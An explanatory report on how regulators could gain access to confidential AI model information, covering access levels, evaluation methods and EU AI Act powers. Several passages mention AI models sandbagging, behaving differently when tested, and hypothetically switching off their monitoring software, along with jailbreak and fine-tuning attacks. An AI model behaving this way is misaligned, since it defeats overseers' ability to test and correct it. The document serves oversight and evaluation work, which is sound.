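# Regulators' access to confidential information about AI models: the powers and expertise supervisors need

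## Why confidential model information would go to a specialist agency

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Its developer, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, runs huge amounts of text, images and other data through the program. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs become useful. The weights determine how the model behaves, so anyone who copies them has the model. Most customers never handle the weights. They type a question, the model runs on computers that the developer controls, and they receive an answer.

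The developer has access to almost everything about a model, while everyone else sees its answers, so a government that wants to know whether the model could help someone build a weapon depends largely on what the company chooses to disclose. One proposal would give a specialist public agency the right to see confidential information when it has good reason, and a duty to keep that information confidential. Bank supervisors already work roughly this way.

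### What a developer knows

Model information means everything a developer knows or holds about a model. It includes the weights, the code that trains and runs the model, the training data, and logs of what customers do with the product. It also includes safeguards, such as filters that block requests about explosives, and the results of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what it does when someone tries to make it misbehave. Internal documents in which staff argued over whether the model was ready for release are also model information.

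*Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy* (Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues, 2024) lists what agencies need from digital companies in general, including some items an outsider would not think to request. The list includes records of models that a company trained but never released, with the reasons for preferring one version over another. It also includes internal communications, lines of responsibility and the measures managers use to judge staff, because these show how a company trades one aim against another. The paper recommends that agencies read source code where programmers wrote the rules by hand, as in some software that links DNA from a crime scene to a stored genome. But it cautions that with machine learning, code can distract from the data, training settings and weights that shape the system's behaviour.

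Some of the most important information concerns models that nobody outside the company has used, so testing the public product would not reveal it. Wills points out in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that officials with access could learn of capabilities a developer has found but not yet announced, and could follow how the developer uses AI tools in its own work.

Agencies also need information that companies have not yet produced. Companies sometimes say they lack the data, or choose not to study their own systems, so Cohen and colleagues would let agencies order a company to run a test and hand over the results. Otherwise, a developer could avoid reporting a bad result by not running the test that would reveal it.

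### Why the company keeps it secret

Much of this information qualifies as a trade secret, which American and European Union law both define roughly as information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. Publication permanently destroys a trade secret. Delegated access depends on the holder being able to show the secret to someone who has a duty of confidence without losing the legal protection.

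Developers keep information about their models secret partly because of competition. A rival who learned how a developer chose its data, or which expensive experiments failed, could avoid the same expense. Security is another reason, since a detailed account of where the weights are stored and how the company guards them would help a thief. The risk of misuse makes AI different from most other industries that keep secrets. Someone who knows exactly how a filter recognises a forbidden request can word the request to get past it, and if they also have the weights, they can try to remove the safeguards altogether. For this reason, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, treats the rapid spread of models as a regulatory problem in its own right.

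The legal scholar Frank Pasquale (2015) argues in *The Black Box Society*, a study of internet and finance companies, that some businesses also use secrecy to avoid or confuse regulation. One of the book's examples comes from litigation against drug companies, some of which had published their most favourable studies and hidden others with serious safety implications. Outsiders cannot tell whether a claim of confidentiality protects an invention or hides a bad test result, so someone has to examine the information itself.

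### Publish it, delegate it, or leave it

Broadly, a company can publish the information, show it only to a public agency, or keep it to itself. The choice can differ by item. For example, a company might publish a summary of its safety tests, show an agency the full results, and let nobody copy the weights.

Unless a law or agreement provides otherwise, confidential information about an AI model stays with the company. Secrecy of this kind can leave important questions unanswered, as it did in *Jennings v. Buchanan*, an American dispute over a seat in Congress. Electronic voting machines had recorded no choice on about 18,000 ballots, and the losing side wanted to examine the machines and their software. The manufacturer successfully invoked trade-secret privilege, and the litigation never established what had happened. Developers of AI models do test their own products, and Anderljung and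 colleagues call self-regulation an important first step. But they doubt it will be enough, partly because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and escape notice.

Publishing the details of an algorithmic system works in some cases, but it can help people evade systems that make predictions. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (de Laat, 2017) starts from the intuitively appealing idea of letting everyone see the data, the algorithm and the way an organisation uses it. A hotel owner who learns that a ranking site counts cleanliness will clean the rooms, which is what guests wanted. Predictive systems, however, rely on indicators that merely accompany the thing of interest. Suppose a tax office's software treats large charitable donations as a warning sign. A tax evader who finds this out stops donating and goes on evading.

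Gaming of this kind is one of four objections that de Laat examines. Another is privacy, since published datasets would expose the people in them. Companies also object that they would lose their competitive edge. De Laat is not wholly convinced, because open-source software firms survive despite publishing their code, but concedes that most companies reject the comparison. Finally, many algorithms are so hard to interpret that publishing them would explain little. De Laat concludes that, for now, only oversight bodies with a duty of secrecy should see everything, while each person affected by a decision should receive an explanation of it. De Laat presents this conclusion as provisional, since the case for opening algorithms to the public would revive if designers learned to make ones that resist manipulation and that people can understand.

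De Laat had loan approvals and tax inspections in mind. The argument about gaming seems to apply more strongly to general-purpose models, because a user who games a weapons filter may hurt people who have no connection with the developer, while a borrower who games a credit model gets a loan that the bank would have refused.

### Qualified transparency

The idea of showing company secrets only to officials predates the current AI industry. In *Beyond Innovation and Competition*, Pasquale (2010) called it "qualified transparency" and proposed it for search engines and internet service providers. The article accepted that these companies had real reasons for secrecy, so it argued that they should disclose their methods only to the relevant regulators.

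According to this argument, ordinary users cannot do the checking. One customer of the American provider Comcast spent six weeks working out that the company was apparently blocking file-sharing with fake packets of data, made to look as if they came from the user. Few people have the skill or patience for that, and users have almost no reason to try when the harm falls on third parties. Similarly, a customer who gets good help from an AI model with a spreadsheet has no reason to find out whether the model would also help a stranger attack a hospital's network.

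Officials without access to confidential information fare little better. In 2002 the US Federal Trade Commission told search companies to separate paid results clearly from ordinary ones. Pasquale observes that to check compliance, the commission would have needed to understand how a search engine produced its ordinary results, which it had no systematic way to do. Pasquale therefore proposed a standing council of lawyers, engineers and programmers to investigate complaints and advise the agencies. A permanent council could build up expertise, whereas a court would start from nothing in each new case. It could also investigate events as they happened, before companies discarded the data.

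Compensation would not fully answer the companies' objection. If a government published the recipe for a drilling fluid, it could in principle pay the owner for the loss. But publishing a search engine's ranking method would also help spammers, which would harm every user. Publishing details of an AI model's safeguards would similarly help people get around them, and the harm would extend beyond the company.

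### Trusting a body that the public cannot check

Under delegated access, citizens have to trust an agency they cannot check, just as they previously had to trust the company. The legal scholar David Levine raised this problem in 2007 when discussing a suggestion to deposit the secret software in voting machines with a trusted third party. Levine doubted that a government-run or government-appointed body would reliably protect the public, and noted that the arrangement has no basis once an agency undermines the law it should apply. Pasquale cites the passage and accepts that any such scheme must eventually answer this objection.

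The proposed answer is that an agency can publish its findings and reasons while withholding the secrets. Pasquale's council would issue reports on suspect practices. Its experts might work in "reading rooms", where they could inspect material without taking it away. For an AI model, an agency might report how often a safeguard failed in tests, what the developer changed afterwards, and why the agency then did not object to release. It would withhold the prompts that defeated the safeguard. Readers could judge the reasoning and compare it with later events, though they would have to take the evidence on trust.

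How reassuring this is depends on whether the agency publishes its reasons. Pasquale modelled his proposal on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews American surveillance requests in secret. Three years after the article appeared, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that this court had approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. In 2015, once other judges could hear a challenge to the programme, a federal appeals court held that the statute did not authorise it. The episode does not refute delegated access, but it is a strong argument for legally requiring the agency to publish its reasons.

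Another remedy is to let more people outside the agency take part in monitoring. Cohen and colleagues want agencies to involve journalists, academic researchers, workers and affected communities, and propose a public institute that would arrange access for researchers and manage the risks to confidentiality. Wider access makes a lazy or compliant agency easier to detect, but it also makes leaks more likely, so it suits summaries of test results but not model weights.

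### What access cannot do by itself

An honest agency may still fail to understand what it sees. *Seeing without knowing*, which sets out ten limits of transparency as an ideal, argues against equating seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity, which call for different remedies: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical literacy, and the complexity of the system itself.

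The simplest obstacle for a regulator is deliberate secrecy, where the company has the information but will not show it. A legal right of access, backed by penalties, addresses only this obstacle.

Reading and writing code is a specialist skill, so an office of lawyers would learn little from a developer's files. A regulator needs trained staff to understand them, and a company can exploit the lack of such staff. Pasquale's book describes "obfuscation", in which a firm gives an investigator full access without revealing anything useful. It answers a request for information with, say, 30 million pages of documents and leaves the investigator to search them.

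Some models are too complex for even skilled readers to understand. Burrell attributed this to a mismatch between the way machine learning optimises over very many variables at once and the way people reason. De Laat describes how the difficulty grows from one technique to the next. Anyone can follow a single decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, from top to bottom. When several hundred trees vote on the answer, no single tree explains the outcome. In a neural network, the kind of system behind today's language models, an examiner can print out every weight and still not see how much each input counted.

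Here an agency needs tests that vary the input and record what changes, or tools that measure activity inside the model. De Laat describes an early example, a set of measures that estimate how much each variable contributed to a decision such as a loan refusal. Large language models are far harder to analyse, and even expert examiners with good tools will understand them only partly.

A legislature can create a right of access by passing a law, but recruiting people who can use it takes years, and some of the tools they need haven't been invented yet. An agency could easily end up with broad powers and securely stored data that nobody on its staff can interpret.

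### Regulators and supervisors

Whether the agency is a regulator or a supervisor also matters. A regulator writes general rules and enforces them. A supervisor monitors particular firms, with standing rights to their information and discretion over how to act on it. One body can do both jobs, or different bodies can do them. The European Central Bank, for example, supervises the euro area's largest banks under rules that come mainly from EU legislators.

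Wills argues that supervision suits advanced AI because nobody yet knows what the right rules are. Bank supervisors read internal documents, interview employees at every level, review new products before launch and require changes when a pattern worries them. A similar scheme for AI would rest on a legal prohibition, such as a ban on training models with more than a set amount of computing power unless the company submitted to supervision. Supervisors would begin by collecting reports and spreading good safety practice among developers. If serious risks emerged, they could delay a release or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. Governments would gain expertise and early warning without fixing detailed rules too soon.

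Wills also lists what can go wrong. Officials can use their discretion arbitrarily, and companies may not know what compliance requires. Officials may also grow too deferential to the firms they oversee, a mild form of regulatory capture, especially when those firms pay far better than the state. An agency that holds many companies' secrets attracts hackers. Wills judges that these risks don't outweigh the benefits.

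Unaccountable secrecy is nevertheless a greater worry with supervisors than with regulators. A regulator who suspects a breach asks for the relevant documents, and if a fine follows, the company can normally challenge the decision in court. Supervisors look before they suspect anything, so they see far more, and they can settle a matter with informal advice that outsiders never hear about.

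## What can be inspected, and what each level of access shows

A right to inspect a company's information leaves open how much access to the model an examiner should have. Letting an official type questions is a small burden on the developer, while handing over the weights puts the whole product at risk. The usual names for these levels of access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and added outside-the-box access for everything that surrounds the model. The paper was written with independent auditors in mind, but a government examiner would run the same tests.

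### Black-box access

With black-box access, the examiner sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs. This is enough to score the model's answers to standard sets of questions and to attack it by searching for wording that produces a forbidden answer. The examiner can also develop an attack on a different model whose weights are public, then try it on the closed one. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began this way.

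An examiner's findings depend heavily on which version of the model is tested. The public product has filters, and its developer has trained it to refuse some requests. If it does not explain how to grow a pathogen, the examiner cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or a safeguard blocked the answer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes in black-box access several things that ordinary customers never get: a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse; copies saved partway through training; the model's written reasoning; and a switch that turns the filters off. None of these requires a view of the model's internals.

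Some researchers see black-box access as a sensible default. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes it as the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields evidence about the actual system. The same tests work on any model design and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The paper also says the results are sure to match the system's behaviour in practice, but this is true only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in use.

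Black-box testing does not show why a model fails. It also cannot show whether a result comes from the model or from a filter unless the developer lets the examiner switch the filter off. A developer who learns the test questions can train the model to answer them correctly without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers does not help much. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that such explanations often do not match the process that produced the answer.

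This level of access poses the least risk to the developer, though a dishonest examiner could use a helpful-only model to get help with a cyberattack.

### Grey-box access

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, most often the probabilities from which each word is chosen. A language model writes its answer one fragment at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next fragment before the software picks one. A black-box examiner sees only the fragments picked, while an examiner who can see the probabilities can multiply those for each fragment of a particular answer to calculate how likely the model was to give it, even if it never does so during the test. Charnock and colleagues note that this gives more precise results from fewer samples, which can partly make up for a short testing period.

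They also class fine-tuning on the examiner's own data as grey-box access. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, usually on a small set of examples. Casper and colleagues class it as white-box access. Readers therefore cannot tell from the term "grey-box access" whether an agency could retrain the model, and an agency would do better to list the operations it carried out.

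The probabilities cover only the prompts the examiner tried, and they do not show why the model favours one answer over another. An outsider who analyses enough of them can also infer confidential design details, including the model's size and parts of its architecture.

### White-box access

An examiner with white-box access can see the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes an input. The examiner can also modify the model and compute gradients, which show how a small change in any weight or activation would alter the output.

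Gradients make attacks much more efficient. The examiner can use them to calculate which changes in wording push the model towards the forbidden answer, instead of guessing. The resulting prompt often looks like gibberish, so a person typing prompts would be unlikely to find it.

Activations can show what information the model is using. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. By prompting alone, the auditor can only compare the model's answers. With access to activations, the auditor can train a simple classifier to predict from them whether the user has said they are liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the model is probably not adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This is better evidence than sample answers, but it isn't proof, because a poor classifier would also fail.

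Even full white-box access does not reveal what the developer's staff knew or how customers use the product. It also creates a risk for the developer that someone will copy the model. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise called "de facto white-box" access, one of several secure arrangements. The developer's servers run any analysis the examiner submits, and the weights stay on those servers.

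### Prompting a model and modifying it

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested whether modifying a model reveals more than prompting it. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose weights Meta had published, and used eight "unlearning" methods to try to remove its knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They saved eight versions from each method and added one that another team had released, for a total of 65 models. They then attacked each model in eleven ways, five that changed only the prompt and six that changed the weights or activations.

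On a multiple-choice biology test where guessing would score about 25%, the original model scored 70%. The most successful unlearning method lowered its score to 26%, and the best prompt attack raised it only to 28%. The best modification to the model brought the score back to 66%, so an examiner limited to prompts would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a private attack that most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. The fine-tuning used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step restored more than 25 percentage points.

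Some of this fine-tuning used biology papers, but it seems to have revived suppressed knowledge and taught the model very little about the subject. The best of the same modifications raised the original model's score only from 70% to 71%. One unlearning method resisted the fine-tuning, with a final score of 36%, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model struggled to write fluent text.

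Fine-tuning can give a supervisor a cautious estimate of a model's risk. It usually reveals at least as much as a customer could extract with prompts, and it directly measures the danger if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. But it can exaggerate the everyday risk from a model that stays on the developer's servers. Che and colleagues found that adding the modification results to the prompt results modestly improved their predictions of the worst prompt attack, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. All the models they tested were derived from one small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

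### Outside-the-box access

Outside-the-box access covers training data, source code, documents, logs and conversations with staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists dozens of items, including board minutes, approval emails, user complaints, records of computing use and interviews with the people who run each process.

These materials help the examiner decide what to test. If the people who rated the model's answers during training all came from a narrow group, that suggests which biases to look for. Internal test results show where the developer has already looked. The training data can also reveal problems directly. Casper and colleagues point to researchers who searched widely used training datasets and found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked.

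The examiner sees the company's own account of itself, which contains little trace of unrecorded decisions and may omit undeclared models entirely. Brundage and colleagues propose comparing records of computing use with the projects a company has declared, because a large secret training run would use a lot of computing power. They consider the comparison technically difficult.

The developer can lose a lot even if it never transfers the model weights, because these files include the data methods and filter settings that rivals and attackers want. Logs also contain customers' private conversations.

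### Depth, information and time

Charnock and colleagues argue that "access" has three parts that a developer can grant separately: access to the model, information about it, and time to use both. They combine these into three levels, AL1 to AL3, for outside evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it may suit |
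|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions, saved copies from training, written reasoning and a switch for the filters | Standing instructions to the model, sensitive topics in the training data, details of safeguards, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or new models that pose low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Adds probabilities, filter responses, control over how the software picks words, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Adds internal test methods and product settings | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
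| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, more flexible fine-tuning and direct access to the filters | Adds full test reports, transcripts and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or when the decision to release depends on the results |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats 20 days as appropriate for most evaluations. Some outside evaluators have had about a week.

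One kind of access cannot simply replace another. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, is hard to find by prompting, even for someone with the full training dataset. Deep access is also of little use to an evaluator without time to build the tools for it. AL3 remains the least proven level. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model, so the case for it rests on experiments with open models, such as those by Che and colleagues.

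The bundles are a convenient shorthand for evaluators, but an agency has less reason to follow them. An official investigating a company's conduct may need its full internal reports but only black-box access to the model.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose an agency wants to know how often a model gives a dangerous answer. It runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

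(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a model completes n trials without a failure, the agency can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. This bound comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the failure rate p, using ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. After 300 clean trials, the bound is about 1%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the agency needs about 30,000 clean trials. Even then, a service that answers ten million requests a day could produce up to 1,000 dangerous answers daily.

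The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. An examiner who writes 100 questions and rewords each one 300 times has 30,000 prompts, but the rewordings of one question will tend to succeed or fail together. The evidence may therefore amount to little more than 100 independent trials, which would make the bound about 3%.

The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose a model fails on every request in Welsh, and Welsh makes up 1% of its traffic. An examiner who tests only in English could collect 30,000 clean results and report an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate, when the true rate is 1 in 100. Testing more English prompts would lower the reported bound without making it more accurate.

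The assumption fails altogether for attackers, because they don't choose prompts at random but search until they find one that works and then reuse it. They have an enormous number to try. Che and colleagues point out that there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens (the fragments of text a model reads) than particles in the known universe.

Deeper access can overcome some of these limits. With usage logs, the examiner can draw test prompts from real requests, so the tests reflect actual use as long as future users resemble past ones. To show by sampling alone that a model gives a certain answer to a certain prompt less than once in a million attempts, an examiner would need about three million trials in which that answer never appears. With access to the model's output probabilities, the examiner can calculate the figure almost at once. With gradients, the examiner can search for inputs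 that cause bad outputs instead of waiting for one to turn up.

A search that finds no problems in a model does not prove that it has none. Casper and colleagues suggest that stronger assurance can come from attacking the model's activations directly, or from understanding its internal computations well enough to predict its behaviour across broad classes of input. Researchers have worked out how networks perform some simple tasks, but nobody can yet do this for everything a large model does.

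### Volkswagen's emissions software

A product can also pass an official test by behaving differently during it. Regulators in the United States and Europe used to check a car's emissions by running it on rollers in a laboratory at speeds set by a published schedule. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that turned the emissions controls fully on only during such tests. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

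*How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, reconstructs the method from the engine software. If the temperatures and air pressure at the start were compatible with a laboratory, the software treated the car as under test. It then tracked the car's distance against time. Each official test has a known distance-time curve, and later versions of the software stored several of these. Once the car no longer matched any stored curve, the software switched to its dirtier road setting. Some versions from 2014 also checked the steering wheel's angle.

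A 2014 study by a West Virginia University team and the International Council on Clean Transportation led regulators to Volkswagen's emissions scheme, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The study was a black-box test that measured the cars' emissions in normal use rather than under official test conditions, and it did not require access to their software.

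Inspecting the software could have exposed the scheme years earlier and shown that it was deliberate. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that scanned 926 versions of the engine software and flagged possible cheating code in 406 of them, at least a hundred times faster than testing cars on rollers. Even so, an inspector could easily have missed the scheme. Bosch, the supplier, called the switch an "acoustic condition" in its documents, as if it concerned engine noise. Bosch apparently wrote the code while the carmakers chose the settings, so an inspector would have needed both. The scanning program also looked only for stored driving curves, so Contag and colleagues had to find a different device in the Fiat 500X by hand. That device made one of the car's pollution controls work less often once the engine had been running for 26 minutes and 40 seconds.

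Cohen and colleagues note that Uber also singled out its inspectors, using data analysis to identify city transport officials and reject their ride requests. An AI model may act differently under test even though nobody programmed it to. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, raised this possibility about the low rates of deception it measured in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a model learned this behaviour in training, it would be stored in the weights, and an inspector would not find it by reading the source code.

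An examiner can check whether a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use by comparing test results with usage logs. If the behaviour differs, white-box access lets the examiner look for activations that change when an input resembles a test.

### Matching the question to the access

An agency that first decides what it needs to find out can often request less access. Cohen and colleagues give the example of discriminatory advertising on social media. An agency can largely establish whether a platform discriminates by submitting test inputs from outside, but it needs to look inside the system to learn how the discrimination happens and how to intervene.

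To determine whether a dangerous capability is absent or only suppressed, an examiner can start with the least intrusive test that could settle the question, which is black-box access to a helpful-only version of the model with the filters off. If the model performs the task, it has the capability and the examiner can stop. If it fails, the developer may have suppressed the knowledge, or the model may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The examiner can then fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. Quick recovery of the capability suggests it was suppressed. If repeated attempts fail and the model still works well on other tasks, the capability is probably absent. White-box access makes sense when the result is still unclear and a mistake would be serious.

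An examiner can start checking whether a reported test took place without access to the model, by looking at the company's records. These should include dated logs, the raw answers, the scoring rules and the version tested. The examiner can then rerun a random sample of the questions on that version, which requires only black-box access. Asking for every run of the test also helps, since a company that ran it ten times might report only the best result. This kind of checking belongs to the second of four levels of assurance in Brundage and colleagues' scheme. It can expose selective reporting and gaps between policy and practice, but it could miss a sophisticated fraud. A signed statement from the company that the test took place provides even less assurance.

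To find out what a company knew before it released a model, an examiner needs test reports, incident records, staff messages and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release, followed by interviews where the documents are unclear. The model's weights do not contain this information. A request limited to one model and a few months would expose fewer secrets than a general search. It would also make it harder for the company to bury the answer in millions of irrelevant pages, the tactic Pasquale describes.

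### Whether an examiner needs the training algorithm

Developers have resisted showing their code. While lobbying on a draft of the EU AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated, but it is mostly right about one kind of code, the training algorithm, when regulators want to know what a finished model can do. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights, and it can produce a harmless or a dangerous model depending on the data and the behaviour the developer rewards. Testing the finished model is a far more direct way to learn what it can do.

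Examiners need a record of the choices made in training more often than they need the algorithm. An examiner can find out whether a developer trained its model on the questions in a safety test by searching the training data for them. To learn why a model flatters its users, the examiner would look at the answers that raters preferred. Neither task requires the algorithm, which may be among the company's most valuable secrets.

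Fine-tuning is a partial exception. Good settings can take weeks or months to find, so Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors use the developer's existing code. An examiner could run that code on the developer's servers without reading it.

The algorithm matters when an investigator suspects that a programming error in training caused a serious failure, or when the developer's safety argument rests on a new training method. It would also matter if an agency demanded what Cohen and colleagues call full reproducibility, which means a copy of all the data, code and operating conditions needed to repeat the training or reproduce the outputs. Their examples are systems where mistakes would be dire, such as voting machines and power grids, and companies that have already deceived a government monitor. They warn that preserving everything for a very large system could take a lot of storage,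 labour and computing power.

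## When a regulator may demand access

An agency may want a developer's full test reports and a week with a version of the model that has its filters off. If the developer refuses, whether the agency can insist depends on the kind of access the law gives it. Under access for cause, officials must state a new reason each time before they see confidential material. Under standing access, which bank supervisors have, officials may see it at any time, because submitting to oversight is a condition of being in the business.

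Standing access matters most before anything has visibly gone wrong. It might let an official read an alarming test result in the week the developer produced it, whereas an official who needs a specific reason to demand access might never learn of the test.

### The case for standing access

A supervisor's right to information is hard to separate from the discretion to act on it. A broad right already involves discretion, because an official who may ask for any document has to choose which ones to request. Without the power to act on what they read, officials would also have little influence over a company that ignored a warning.

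Wills sees several advantages in the combination. Supervisors can start with informal guidance and escalate only if they need to. They can look at new things as the technology changes, without waiting for new legislation. Companies also have a reason to volunteer bad news, since doing so may lead to lighter oversight.

In banking, much of this work is routine. Large American banks send their supervisors internal figures daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly, and supervisory staff spend most of their time reading them. Staff also ask managers how they concluded that a decision was safe and, less often, examine one subject in depth. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, assigns teams to individual large banks, so its staff learn how each bank works and whom to ask. They mostly check that the bank has a sound process for managing its risks, and examine the underlying data when a question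 is especially important or the bank's summary looks misleading. A supervisor of AI developers could similarly read their risk assessments routinely and rerun a test only when the result was surprising.

Companies find it harder to game a regulator that watches them continuously. A company that knows which five figures the regulator wants each quarter can improve those figures, but it cannot easily prepare for a question it does not expect. Large, complicated firms also take a long time to understand, and an investigator who arrives after an accident has to start from the beginning.

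When a regulator needs access also depends on how quickly the danger can change. Inspecting a product at launch and only occasionally afterwards works if the danger changes slowly, but a bank can deteriorate within days. AI developers use their most advanced models internally before release, including for research on the next models, and an inspection tied to the release date would miss anything that went wrong during that time.

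All this is expensive, so it makes sense only where accidents would do great harm and there are few firms to watch. The Federal Reserve has limited its fullest supervision to about eight banking groups, and only a handful of American companies build the most capable AI models. If dozens of firms could build them, regulators would struggle to afford a dedicated team for each.

The comparison with banking is imperfect because bank supervisors have widely accepted measures of risk, while researchers do not agree on how to measure the safety of an AI model. This could be an argument for flexible oversight, since nobody could write a good fixed rule. But without agreed measures, a developer also has little to cite when it thinks a supervisor has made a mistake.

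### Arbitrary power, burden and mission creep

Officials with wide discretion can treat similar firms differently, or retaliate against one that has criticised them. To address this risk, Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should use supervision only when no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision can achieve it. The paper concludes that frontier AI meets this test. The test is useful to a legislature, but it does little for a company that is already under supervision and thinks an official has been unfair. That company needs more ordinary protections, such as written reasons for decisions and a right of appeal.

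Supervision also takes up engineers' and managers' time, and an overcautious supervisor could delay a useful product. Wills's proposal to begin with light supervision would ease the burden at first. Repeated dealings should restrain both sides to some extent, because a supervisor who makes pointless demands loses the company's cooperation, and a company that seems to be hiding something invites a longer and more burdensome examination. But this restrains the company only if the supervisor notices the signs of hiding. Staff can keep a conversation out of the records by having it in person, and supervisors rely heavily on the company to select and summarise what they read. Investigators with access for cause have the same problem, though, and know less about where to look.

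Mission creep is harder to prevent. An agency that Congress set up to stop AI-assisted weapons might begin asking about political bias or job losses because it already has the files. Wills proposes to cover only the developers of the most capable models, measured by computing power or something similar, and to limit the mandate to the most serious risks. A computing threshold determines which companies the agency oversees, but not what it may ask them. A law could go further and list the purposes for which officials may request and use information. This would partly restore access for cause, since officials would have to connect each request to a listed purpose.

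### Stated reasons in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the main European law on AI, mostly grants regulators access for cause. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, largely depended on cooperation until it gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had said that information requests and, where necessary, model access would become mandatory from August, as Ana Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe.

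Article 91 allows the Commission to request information from a provider, the Act's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market. The Commission may ask for the documentation that the Act requires the provider to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess whether the provider is complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission makes a request.

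Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It may do so only if the information from an Article 91 request was insufficient to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. A demand for access to the model must state its reasons as well as its purpose. A separate regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the procedure, including how the Commission selects independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

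The second ground applies "in particular" after a qualified alert under Article 90. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office this alert if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel must give the facts and its reasons. Isalia Stieffatre reported for Agence Europe that the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. The Office has no duty to act, and it may investigate systemic risks without an alert.

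Different rules apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives the task of supervising these systems to national market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale.

| Provision | Who may ask | What they may ask for | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Commission | Documents and answers about a general-purpose model | Needed to assess compliance |
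| Article 92 | AI Office | Access to the model, including source code | Earlier answers were insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
| Article 74(12) | National authority | Documentation and training, validation and test data of a high-risk system | Relevant and limited to what its tasks require |
| Article 74(13) | National authority | Source code of a high-risk system | Necessary to assess conformity, and other checks are exhausted or proved insufficient |

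A national authority that suspects a hiring tool of discrimination must examine the documents and data, and run the tests they make possible, before it can read the code. On paper, the AI Office can get to the code of a far more powerful model with less preparation, because it can seek access on the ground of systemic risk without trying anything else first. The higher stakes probably justify the difference. But code explains relatively little about a model that learned its behaviour from data, so the AI Office would often do well to follow the same order as the national authorities.

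### Needing the information to justify the request

Requiring a regulator to show cause before it can demand access can be circular. Suppose a developer's internal test finds that a new model can switch off the software that monitors it. The test report would be a strong reason to investigate, but the regulator may not be able to see it without an investigation.

A request under Article 91 of the AI Act must have a purpose, but the Commission does not have to show that it suspects a breach. Officials still have to specify what they want, which is difficult when they don't know which reports exist. They can ask for a category, such as every test of hacking ability since January, but the wider the category, the harder it is to argue that they need all of it.

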